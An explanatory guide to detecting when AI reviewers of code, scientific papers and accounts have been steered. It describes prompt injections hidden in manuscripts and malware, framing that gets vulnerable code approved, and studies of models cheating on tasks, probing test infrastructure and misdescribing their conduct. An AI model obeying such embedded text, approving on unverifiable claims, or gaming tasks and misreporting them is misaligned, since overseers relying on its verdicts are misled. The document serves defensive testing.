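# How to tell when an AI's expert verdict has been steered

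## What it means for an AI verdict to be steered

AI systems now do some of the reviewing that trained professionals used to do alone. They check whether changes to computer programs are safe to run, assess scientific manuscripts, and look for misstatements in company accounts. Some of them have an official role in peer review, where researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Since its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that runs a large annual conference, has given every submission an AI-written review alongside the human ones. But 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI, according to figures in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences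 in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out.

The people whose work is under review have a stake in the result, and some of them have tried to influence the AI.

A *verdict* is the conclusion an AI reviewer gives on the material it reviews, such as "safe", "accept" or "no misstatement". The *overseer* is the person or organisation that relies on the verdict and is responsible for it. A *steered verdict* is one that has changed because of someone's deliberate influence rather than the merits of the material.

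| Field | Verdict | Overseer | An example of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | "Safe", on a change to a payment program | The company that runs the program | The change opens a security hole, and the reviewer passes it because the contributor has described it as a routine fix |
| Auditing | "No misstatement", on a year's accounts | The audit firm that signs the opinion | The reviewer drops a question about early-booked revenue because management has added a false note that last year's auditors cleared it |
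| Peer review | "Accept", on a manuscript | The journal editor | The recommendation follows an instruction that the authors hid in the text |

An attempt to influence an AI's verdict steers it only if the verdict changes as a result. If an author hides an instruction in a manuscript and the AI reviewer ignores it, the author has misbehaved but the verdict is not steered. The verdict is also not steered if the manuscript would have earned "accept" anyway. A steered verdict can still be right, if the reviewer would have made a mistake without the instruction. Finding a hidden instruction therefore proves that someone tried to steer the verdict. Showing that the attempt worked requires knowing what the reviewer would have concluded without the instruction.

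### Where the influence comes from

Most known attempts to steer a verdict come from the material's author, who can use framing or prompt injection. *Framing* is anything around the material that suggests how to see it, such as a description, a comment, or a claim that someone has already approved the work. *Prompt injection* is text placed in the material that an AI reads as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the overseer's instructions and the material under review as the same kind of text. The security company ESET calls this an architectural weakness of today's models, which have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Framing doesn't depend on this weakness, and it is harder to rule out because honest submissions also come with descriptions and comments.

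An intruder, a supplier or an employee could also steer verdicts by tampering with the model's training, its standing instructions or a program it relies on. AI code reviewers, for instance, call on other software to unpack compressed files and make scrambled code readable. ESET warns that attackers could in some cases hijack these calls to deliver and run malware. A tool that returned doctored output would be harder to notice, because the model would reason properly from false evidence and an overseer who searched the submission for hidden text would find nothing. A single act of tampering could also affect every verdict the system gives, unlike a trick that an author hides in one submission.

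The model itself can also steer a verdict. Developers train models partly by rewarding success at tasks, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model acting as a reviewer might, for example, report the result of a test it never ran. The safety startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The two lower figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the two higher ones are reported in 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). These figures cover cheating in general, so they can't be read as rates of steered verdicts.

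A steered verdict has followed something other than the merits of the case. That matters more to an overseer than whether the model did it "deliberately", which is debatable, and asking the model about it may not help. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran cybersecurity tests on five leading models, and all five took banned shortcuts. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

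### Why steering differs from ordinary error

AI reviewers make many mistakes even when no one is steering them, and these tend to occur where the material is long, unusual or hard. An overseer can measure how common such mistakes are in a sample of past cases and expect roughly the same rate next month if the work stays similar, but can't predict steered mistakes this way.

People are most likely to steer a verdict when they have the most to gain from it. Nobody bothers to influence the verdict on a change to a help page, but someone might try hard to influence the verdict on a change to the module that handles payments. An AI reviewer with an excellent record on ordinary submissions may therefore be wrong on the ones that matter most, and its average accuracy will barely reflect those errors. Incentives also affect timing. Lin points out that authors could insert a hidden instruction while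 a paper is under review, when it is most useful to them, and remove it before publication.

The person steering a verdict also wants it to look right. Lin sorted the hidden instructions in 18 manuscripts by type. Most simply demanded praise or acceptance, but three manuscripts carried a detailed outline for the whole review, including small, easily fixed weaknesses for the AI to mention. A review written to that outline has strengths, criticisms and a sensible tone, so an editor looking for signs of a careless or broken reviewer would find none. An ordinary error often comes with a garbled reason or a reference to something that isn't in the paper, because nobody has tried to make it look right.

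Steering adapts to the checks. The group behind the malware described below already had its programs look for well-known analysis tools on the victim's machine, and it now seems to be allowing for AI as well. Models can also adapt when they are the source of the steering. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning against cheating, and in 8.5% with the sternest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more under the warnings. A check that covered only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

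Unlike ordinary errors, deliberate steering can be changed to evade detection, so a detection method that worked last year on known tricks may do worse once the people it is meant to catch have learned about it.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers first drew wide attention in July 2025, when the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported them in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Lin's own search found 18, all on one preprint server popular with computer scientists. Lin found none on four other servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers. Lin treats the 18 as a lower bound, since the search could only catch authors who forgot to remove the instructions from their public versions.

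In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China that contained text telling an AI reviewer to praise the paper and leave out criticism. No software caught it. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the publisher opened an investigation after Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the text on LinkedIn. Arsel also blamed the journal's final copyediting, which seemed to have failed. Taylor & Francis then retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, Times Higher Education reported in *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

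According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarizes Retraction Watch's reporting, the retracted paper's authors confirmed to its publisher that they had put a concealed instruction into a revised version of the manuscript. If this second-hand account is right, the instruction probably came too late to influence the first round of reviews, and it is unclear whether it influenced a later one. A hidden instruction can only have an effect if a reviewer gives the paper to an AI, and it is not publicly known whether any reviewer did so here.

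Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found another case while searching for hidden instructions out of curiosity. He searched the text of a preprint for a word typical of such instructions and found an instruction inside a figure, too small and too close in colour to the graph for a reader to notice. It asked for a balanced but favourable review. The journal version of the paper does not contain it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Here too there is no evidence that the instruction affected a review, since the paper was published but might have been published anyway.

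Some authors have defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin is unconvinced, because a real trap would plant something neutral or absurd that revealed the AI's involvement without helping the author, whereas every instruction in the 18 manuscripts favoured its author. Lin's argument seems right, although Lin also notes that many of the instructions were near-identical, which suggests that people were copying a trick from one another and were not all planning a careful deception.

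The effect of such text depends on how the reviewer uses the AI. In Lin's informal test, hidden instructions made no difference when the AI was explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Controlled experiments, discussed later, have found large effects under other conditions.

### Malware that interferes with its own inspection

In September 2026 ESET described a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that would bring in more malware. ESET found that the attackers had added a comment, which is text the computer skips when it runs the script. The comment contained a decoy request of the kind AI models refuse on safety grounds. An AI scanner reading the file from the top might refuse the request and never reach the malicious code.

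So the attackers were trying to prevent a verdict rather than get a false "safe". A refusal gains them a delay at most if the system queues unfinished scans for a human analyst, but it has the same effect as an approval if the system lets through everything the scanner did not flag. ESET recommends that a missing answer should trigger further checks, and that no single AI model should have the sole authority to call code safe. ESET does not say whether the trick worked on any scanner in Ukraine.

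Other attackers have tried to get a false verdict directly. In a campaign that spread malicious software packages, according to ESET, the security firm StepSecurity found a file containing an instruction for any AI analysing it to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In a separate incident, attackers put a huge amount of repeated filler before the malicious part, apparently hoping to reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

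Hidden instructions to AI have also appeared in court filings. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had put them there and had added more after being caught.

None of these cases comes from finance, so the argument about auditing has to rest on experiments rather than a known incident. Companies may still have tried to steer AI auditors, since a company with something to hide in its accounts has at least as strong a motive as an author who wants a publication.

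The cases described here are also a biased sample, because every attempt left readable text that somebody happened to find. An author who removed the text in time would not be on the list, and neither would someone who tampered without touching the submission. The cases show that people try to steer AI reviewers, but not how often they try or how often they succeed.

### Counting steered verdicts

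Any check for steering will miss some steered verdicts and raise the alarm over some honest ones. Three numbers describe the situation:

- The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that the check flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases that the check flags.
- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad before anyone makes a check.

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 AI code-review verdicts a week and five of them are steered. Nobody knows the true figure for any real firm. In each of the five, the AI reviewer called a change "safe" when it would otherwise have reported a real flaw. When the firm looks for steering, these five are the bad cases and the other 995 count as good, even though some of those will be wrong through ordinary error.

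The base rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Suppose the firm buys a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In an average week, the check will flag four of the five steered verdicts and about 20 of the 995 others.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge such a check. If five of every 1,000 verdicts are steered, a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time but miss all five. Only the check with the 80% detection rate is useful, because it would catch four of the five, but it would score lower, at roughly 97.9%, because it would get about 21 verdicts wrong.

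The firm does not know that five verdicts are steered, or which five, and all 1,000 of its reports read well.

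## Testing whether framing changes an AI code review

To test whether the text around the code influenced an AI's review, an overseer can give the same AI the same code again, change only that text, and see whether the verdict changes. This is called a *matched-pair test*. It is useful because even a well-written report doesn't show whether the surrounding text influenced it. The test suits code review because a description can't make code safe or unsafe. For example, a program that lets strangers read private files does so regardless of who wrote it or how they described it.

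### How a matched-pair test works

Programmers usually submit work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that comes with a title, a description and short notes called commit messages. The code may also contain comments. All of this text is framing, and AI review tools normally read it along with the code. A test of its influence has four steps:

1. Choose code with a known status. The best material is pairs of files, one with a real vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) and one from after the developers repaired it.
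2. Write at least two versions of the surrounding text. One is neutral and might only list the files that changed. Another makes the claim under test, for instance that the code is secure. The code, the model and its settings stay the same.
3. Run every version several times, each time in a new session so that the reviewer has no record of its earlier answer.
4. Compare the verdicts case by case and count the changes in each direction.

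The repeats matter because a language model's output is partly random. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) covers ten runs of each of 26 prompts with recent Claude models. The most common verdict appeared about 81% of the time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. If a reviewer chooses between two verdicts and gives its usual one 81% of the time, two identical runs will disagree about 31% of the time (2 × 0.81 × 0.19). A tester who ran each version only once could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of framing.

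Researchers often use McNemar's test for the comparison in step 4, which counts only the cases where the verdict changed. Suppose a reviewer catches ten vulnerabilities with neutral text that it misses with reassuring text, and no verdicts change in the other direction. If framing made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests (2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002).

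Four flips in each direction would not be evidence of an overall effect, but framing might still be pushing some verdicts up and others down. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) attributed the same code either to a senior security engineer or to a new junior developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the senior engineer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to the junior developer. Its average detection rate hardly changed. Only repeated runs of the same cases can show whether such flips are opposing effects or chance.

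The test should include repaired code, because a reviewer that calls everything vulnerable will find every vulnerability and still be useless. The tester should also check whether the reviewer's reasons identify the actual flaw. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, ran two AI reviewers on 12 vulnerable changes to real software, and each blocked 10 of them. One reviewer identified the actual flaw in all 10, while the other, the commercial tool CodeRabbit, did so in only 4. The comparison favors the first tool, because Chen and colleagues built it and had used it to find the 12 vulnerabilities. Even so, a programmer who fixed only what CodeRabbit complained about would often have left the real flaw in place.

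### What happens when a prompt calls the code secure

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 497 files from open-source projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 in which a vulnerability had been repaired. The median file had 707 lines, and the median repair changed only five. Each model judged the files under five framings: a neutral request, a weak or strong suggestion that the code had a flaw, and a weak or strong suggestion that it was secure. The table gives each model's detection rate on the vulnerable files and its false-alarm rate on the repaired ones, under the neutral request and the strong suggestion that the code was secure.

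| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "secure" | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

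Detection fell for every model, although the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. The weak assurance had much less effect. Four models lost under two percentage points, though GPT-4o-mini lost 23 and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 54. Suggesting that the code had a flaw made little difference to most models, which already flagged nearly everything.

The false-alarm rates change the meaning of the most dramatic result. Before the assurance, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files, but it also flagged 96.8% of the repaired ones. After the assurance, it called almost everything safe. In neither case could it tell the two kinds of file apart. But some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flags on repaired files by hand and found that a quarter identified a different, genuine bug. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%.

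Models also reached many correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Under the neutral request, the share of detections in which the model named a problem unrelated to the real vulnerability ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Under the strong assurance, the share of detections with the right reason rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

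Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Claude Opus 4.5 named the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files without the assurance and 55% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 41% and 44%. So for these two models, the lost detections seem to have been mostly lucky ones, in which the model flagged the file without naming the real flaw. GPT-4o-mini did lose nearly everything, naming the right flaw in only 8 of the 247 files. Even a lucky detection has some value to an overseer, because it stops the change until someone has looked at it.

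Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight models and several kinds of framing, including the wording of the task, the author's reputation and the result of an earlier scan. When framing moved the detection rate by one point, it also moved the false-alarm rate by about one point. Framing mostly changed how often the models called code vulnerable, without making them better at recognizing vulnerable code.

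### Real review pipelines, with and without the author's text

In the test of 497 files, the assurance was in the reviewer's instructions, which someone submitting a change normally can't edit. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with text that a submitter controls. They copied the review set-ups of 20 open-source projects, which used either CodeRabbit or Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and submitted 33 changes that each brought back a vulnerability the project had already fixed.

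When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 vulnerable changes it reviewed, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. In 264 trials, stock claims that the code was correct or came from an expert turned only one rejection into an approval, which did not recur on a rerun, and they sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. But framing that adapted to the reviewer's objections got 32 of the 33 known vulnerabilities past these pipelines.

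Newer reviewers may be more resistant. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried persuasive text on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It got between 1.3% and 8.2% of 159 vulnerable changes approved, depending on the reviewer and the kind of text. They allowed at most five attempts per change, about half as many as Alexopoulos and colleagues did, so the results are not directly comparable.

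Alexopoulos and colleagues then removed some or all of the author's text from the successful changes and resubmitted them for review. The table shows how many still got past.

| Text removed | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

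Removing all three eliminated the whole measured effect of the framing, because the four changes that still got past review had also got past with the bare description. Removing the description alone was enough in most of the Claude Code cases but in few of the CodeRabbit ones. With CodeRabbit, a commit message or a comment could produce the effect on its own, so an overseer who removes only some of the text may leave in the part that steers the review.

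### Claims that the code can't confirm

An overseer also needs to know which claims to worry about. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 published vulnerability fixes to restore the original flaws, then presented each one under 15 framings, for a total of 2,250 changes. They kept only the 1,062 changes that at least one of two small, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, wrongly approved. Eight AI review agents then judged those.

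The most effective framings relied on something the reviewer couldn't check from the change itself, such as an earlier approval or another program's requirements. With these two framings, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the vulnerable changes. They did better when the code contradicted the description. For example, GPT-5.4-nano often rejected changes described as supported by new tests, because they contained no new tests. Even the weaker agents rejected more than half of the changes that were described as improving security but removed a protection.

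The three strongest agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every framing, but framing still affected them. GLM-5 did worst with claims of earlier approval. It rejected over 80% of the changes it had approved on that basis when the same code came with a different framing. Other weaknesses were specific to one model, so an overseer has to test the model in use. Emotional appeals, for example, lowered Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80%.

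The filtering makes the absolute rates hard to interpret because they cover only changes that had already fooled a small model. Both filtering models are among the eight agents, so their scores are low partly because of how the changes were selected. The filter also left each framing with a different set of code. But the filtering step covered all 2,250 changes, and claims of earlier approval were among the framings that passed it most often, which supports the main finding.

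SEVRA-Bench also includes only vulnerable changes, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Every condition includes a misleading story, so the results compare framings only with each other, not with a bare submission. Because each agent reviewed each change only once, some of GLM-5's reversals may be due to chance.

### Why one study found no effect

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, came to a very different conclusion. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and gave them to eight models, once without comments and once with comments meant to prevent detection. The changes in detection rates ranged from a 4-point drop to a 5-point rise, and none was statistically significant. Thornton also tried more elaborate false comments on 30 of the programs, and they were no better at preventing detection.

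These findings conflict less than they seem to. Thornton's comments were fixed in advance, and fixed claims also failed in the pipelines that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested. Comments may also be a weak way to influence a reviewer. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, comments alone got only 1.3% of the vulnerable changes past each reviewer.

The programs were also easier to judge, since they typically had 15 to 60 lines and ordinary scanning software could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that the author's reputation shifted detection by about 17 points for flaws that require following a program's logic, but only 9 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern. Thornton also asked the models to look for vulnerabilities, whereas the instructions in SEVRA-Bench didn't mention security.

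The scoring also differed. Thornton counted a detection only if the response contained a keyword for the specific flaw, while Alexopoulos and colleagues counted any verdict of "vulnerable". By Thornton's stricter standard, detection did not fall for Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 497-file test either.

Thornton's averages could still hide real effects. Llama 3.3 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the misleading comments were present and caught 11 others only when they were present. Thornton ran each case once, so we can't tell whether those 23 changes were random or the comments helped in some cases and hurt in others. The split would have had to be at least 17 to 6 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed an effect of less than 11 points on this model. The test was more sensitive for the commercial models, each of which changed its verdict on at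 most eight programs.

Thornton is probably right that a fixed false comment does little to a capable model that is looking for flaws in a short program. The result doesn't extend to long files, full descriptions or authors who adapt. The difference between checkable and uncheckable claims can't explain everything either, since some of Thornton's comments cited outside reviews that the models couldn't verify, and those comments failed too.

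### Rerunning live reviews without the author's account

A matched-pair test can be used on live work, where nobody knows the right verdict in advance. The overseer takes each change that the AI reviewer has approved, removes the author's description of it, and runs the same reviewer again. If the verdict flips from "safe" to "unsafe", a person looks at the change.

The author's account includes the title, description, commit messages, code comments, any attached discussion and the author's name. An AI agent with access to the project could look up the original description, so the second review should use a separate copy of the project that doesn't contain it. The model and its instructions should be the same in both reviews, or a reversed verdict might have another cause.

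Deleting the text doesn't rely on the model obeying a warning to distrust it, and the evidence that such warnings work is mixed. In Thornton's experiment, a warning cut the misses that appeared only with misleading comments from 14 to 4. Shahriar and colleagues measured how often misleading text made a model drop a correct detection. Their strongest warning reduced this rate from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33% to 9% for GPT 5.2, but the rate rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed at 39% or more for all five open models.

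The overseer should also repeat the review with the account left in, because an approval can disappear on a second run even when nothing has been removed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that approvals obtained with their adaptive framing held up in only 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit, with the framing still in place. The overseer should therefore look for a difference between several runs with the account and several without it.

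The firm in the earlier example gets 1,000 verdicts a week, five of them steered. If all 1,000 are "safe", and a single rerun without the account flips 80% of the steered verdicts and 5% of the others, the firm would flag four steered verdicts and about 50 honest ones. The two rates are invented, because Alexopoulos and colleagues removed text only from malicious changes and so couldn't measure how often verdicts on honest changes flip. If the firm ran three such reviews of each change and flagged it only when at least two came back "unsafe", it would flag four or five steered verdicts and about seven honest ones.

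That improvement assumes that verdicts on honest changes flip at random. If a reviewer needs the description to understand an honest change, it will probably reject the change every time without it, and more runs won't help. A flip shows that the author's text affected the verdict but not that the text was false, so the overseer should weigh it with other evidence before accusing anyone.

The method can't reveal a flaw that the reviewer misses with or without the description. It also can't detect influence that remains after the text is removed, such as a false report from a tool the reviewer relies on. Because the test holds the code fixed, it also misses manipulation through code changes. Gong and colleagues showed that people who revise the code in response to a review can get vulnerable changes approved more often than they can with text alone.

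### What is lost without honest context

Most people who submit code describe it honestly, and their descriptions help the reviewer. *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, 2025) reports that written context improved the reviews of eight models more than additional code did. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) found that older models detected security problems better in files with security-related annotations. A reviewer that doesn't know what a change is for can't tell whether it achieves its purpose, and may object to something the project chose deliberately.

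Thornton's advice never to remove comments is stronger than the evidence supports. It is based on DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without comments, but detection rose by three points for Claude Opus 4.6 and four for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek Chat's results with and without misleading comments were also 93% and 89%, and Thornton's test found no significant difference between them.

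Removing the text can also hide evidence of dishonesty. In the pipeline experiment, Claude Code let one vulnerable change through when its description was bare, but rejected it when the description falsely claimed that the change added a protection, because the code did the opposite. In SEVRA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews.

For these reasons, the review without the author's account should be done in addition to the normal review. Thornton tried a version of this by running each review with and without comments and counting a flaw as detected if either run found it. This recovered 20 of 57 missed detections, compared with 17 for removing the comments alone. Adding the results of ordinary scanning software to the reviewer's instructions recovered 27. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, which can only increase when either run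 can raise one.

To keep the useful part of a description, Melo and colleagues also suggest having the reviewer list the author's claims first, then check each one against the code, the tests, the project's history or some independent source. A project can often use its own records to check a claim of earlier approval, the kind of claim that did so much damage in their benchmark.

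## Testing whether wording and false news change AI judgments in science and finance

A code reviewer's verdict should stay the same when only the description changes. The rule is less clear in science and finance, because a paper's wording is part of what a peer reviewer judges, and a news report may be the only evidence a trading program has for an event. Researchers designing a matched-pair test in these fields must first decide which changes should leave the verdict unchanged. In the peer-review experiments, they keep the methods, data and results fixed and change how the paper presents them. In the finance experiments, they keep the genuine information and add or substitute something false.

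### Rewording only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical paper's text. Their sample of 100 papers consisted of 40 rejected by ICLR (a leading machine-learning conference), 40 rejected by a conference for AI-written research, and 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The main results cover the 80 rejected papers, whose authors would have had the most to gain.

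A language model reworded each abstract in three ways, by keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or overstating the paper's contribution. The researchers kept the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini then reviewed each paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with the new one, rating it on a ten-point scale. A rewording counted as a success if the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level.

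At least one of the three rewordings succeeded for about 38% of the papers. Among the successes, the average rating rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The average gain over all 80 papers would be smaller, but one point can turn a rejection into an acceptance because 5 on this scale is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

The 38% success rate is probably a little high. Each paper had three chances to pass a test that it could pass by chance up to 5% of the time, so up to 15% of papers could have counted as successes even if rewording did nothing. Li and colleagues also found that the average rose at least slightly for more than 60% of papers, but this is very weak evidence that rewording works, because even with no real effect, the best of three new averages would beat the original about three times in four, ignoring ties.

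Ratings were easiest to improve for papers that the AI first rated "reject". More than half of these papers got a significantly better rating, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Luck may explain part of this difference, since a paper that got eight harsh reviews by chance will tend to do better in the next eight regardless of its abstract. But the pattern is a problem for a journal that uses AI to screen out weak papers, because an editor has little reason to double-check a paper with a favorable AI review.

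Better abstracts are unlikely to justify the higher scores. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, and a new abstract can't make an experiment any sounder. A standard measure of fluency did not improve either. This evidence is weaker because Li and colleagues assumed, without asking human experts, that both versions of a paper had the same merit.

They didn't test the effect on human editors either. They argue that inflated reviews could move some editors from rejection towards acceptance. This seems likely because, with two of the three kinds of rewording, the eight ratings of a paper agreed more closely with each other. An editor who ran the AI reviewer several times to check whether its verdict was stable would find the steered verdict more convincing than the original.

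Keeping the choice of AI reviewer secret offers only limited protection. Abstracts reworded with one model also raised scores from other models and under other review instructions. This happened less often, but the increases were similar in size when it did. Scores for journal papers were harder to raise. The most effective kind of rewording succeeded for four of the 20 *Nature Communications* papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT 5.4 Mini. These papers are about twice as long as the others, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

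### Edits that break no rule

Larger edits have larger effects. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let an editing program rewrite each paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The program could also rephrase the methods and the analysis of results without changing the facts, but it couldn't alter the data, figures, equations or proofs. On a set of more than 500 recent preprints, scores from three AI reviewers rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The 75.1% isn't comparable with the 38%, because Yang and colleagues defined success differently and let the program edit much more of the paper.

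Emphasizing a paper's strengths reliably raised its scores, while attempts to explain away its weaknesses often backfired. The AI reviewers also sometimes treated a limitation as fixed when the authors had only discussed it. When a review praises the authors for dealing with a problem, an editor can therefore look for the experiment or analysis that dealt with it.

According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single AI rewrite is enough to raise a paper's scores, even without a search program, and it breaks no current conference policy. Authors can even disclose that they used AI to improve their writing. An honest author who wants help with English may therefore get the same advantage as one trying to game the review, and reviewers can't tell from the text what the author intended.

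This makes a live test difficult. With code, the overseer can delete the description and run the review again. With a paper, the overseer could have a model write a neutral abstract from the body and see whether the score falls, but that is close to the rewording that raised scores most in the experiment by Li and colleagues. It might be fairer to review every paper without its abstract, or to replace every abstract in the same way. Li and colleagues tested neither, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the introduction and discussion would still influence the score.

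### Hidden instructions leave something to find

A hidden instruction can have a much stronger effect than a reworded abstract, but it leaves text in the file that has no legitimate purpose. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested very simple instructions on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Ten models reviewed the papers with no added instruction, with an instruction asking for high scores, and with an instruction asking for low scores. The table shows how often five of the models gave an accepting score.

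| Model | No instruction | Instruction to praise | Instruction to criticize |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The instruction to criticize is the better test because most of the models accepted nearly everything anyway, so their scores had little room to rise. By comparison, human reviewers gave accepting scores in 43% of their reviews. A journal that relied on one of the models that accepted the most papers would have a serious problem even if no author hid anything.

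The open models Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 look resistant to hidden instructions in the experiment, but between 56% and 70% of their reviews contained a rating that doesn't exist on the conference's scale. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions well may be easier to manipulate. A model that ignores hidden instructions may be bad at following any instructions, so a tester should also check that it can do the task it was given.

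An invisible instruction only matters if the software that extracts the paper's text picks it up. In Keuper's test, ChatGPT and two common extraction programs did. Google's Gemini web service did not, and neither did one of those programs when it read images of the pages. An editor can therefore scan submissions by extracting the text from both the file and images of its pages, then checking any words that appear only in the text from the file. Keuper expects more elaborate tricks to get past image reading, and very faint text inside a figure might do so.

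These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, with and without an embedded instruction, on models including Gemini 3 Flash. Scans of this kind won't help with a reworded abstract, because every word in it is visible and belongs in the paper.

### When a review's text and its score disagree

Sometimes the review itself contains a warning. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using presentation tricks such as exaggerated gains, selective comparisons and impressive but invented statistics. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that the reviewers would accept real papers at about ICLR's rate of 32%. The reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the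 fabricated papers, depending on the trick, and up to 82% with a slightly lower threshold.

Depending on the trick, o3 raised concerns about research integrity in 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers it reviewed, but still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged. o4-mini gave accepting scores to 50% to 100% of the papers it had flagged, but it flagged fewer than 9% of the papers, so those percentages are based on only a few cases.

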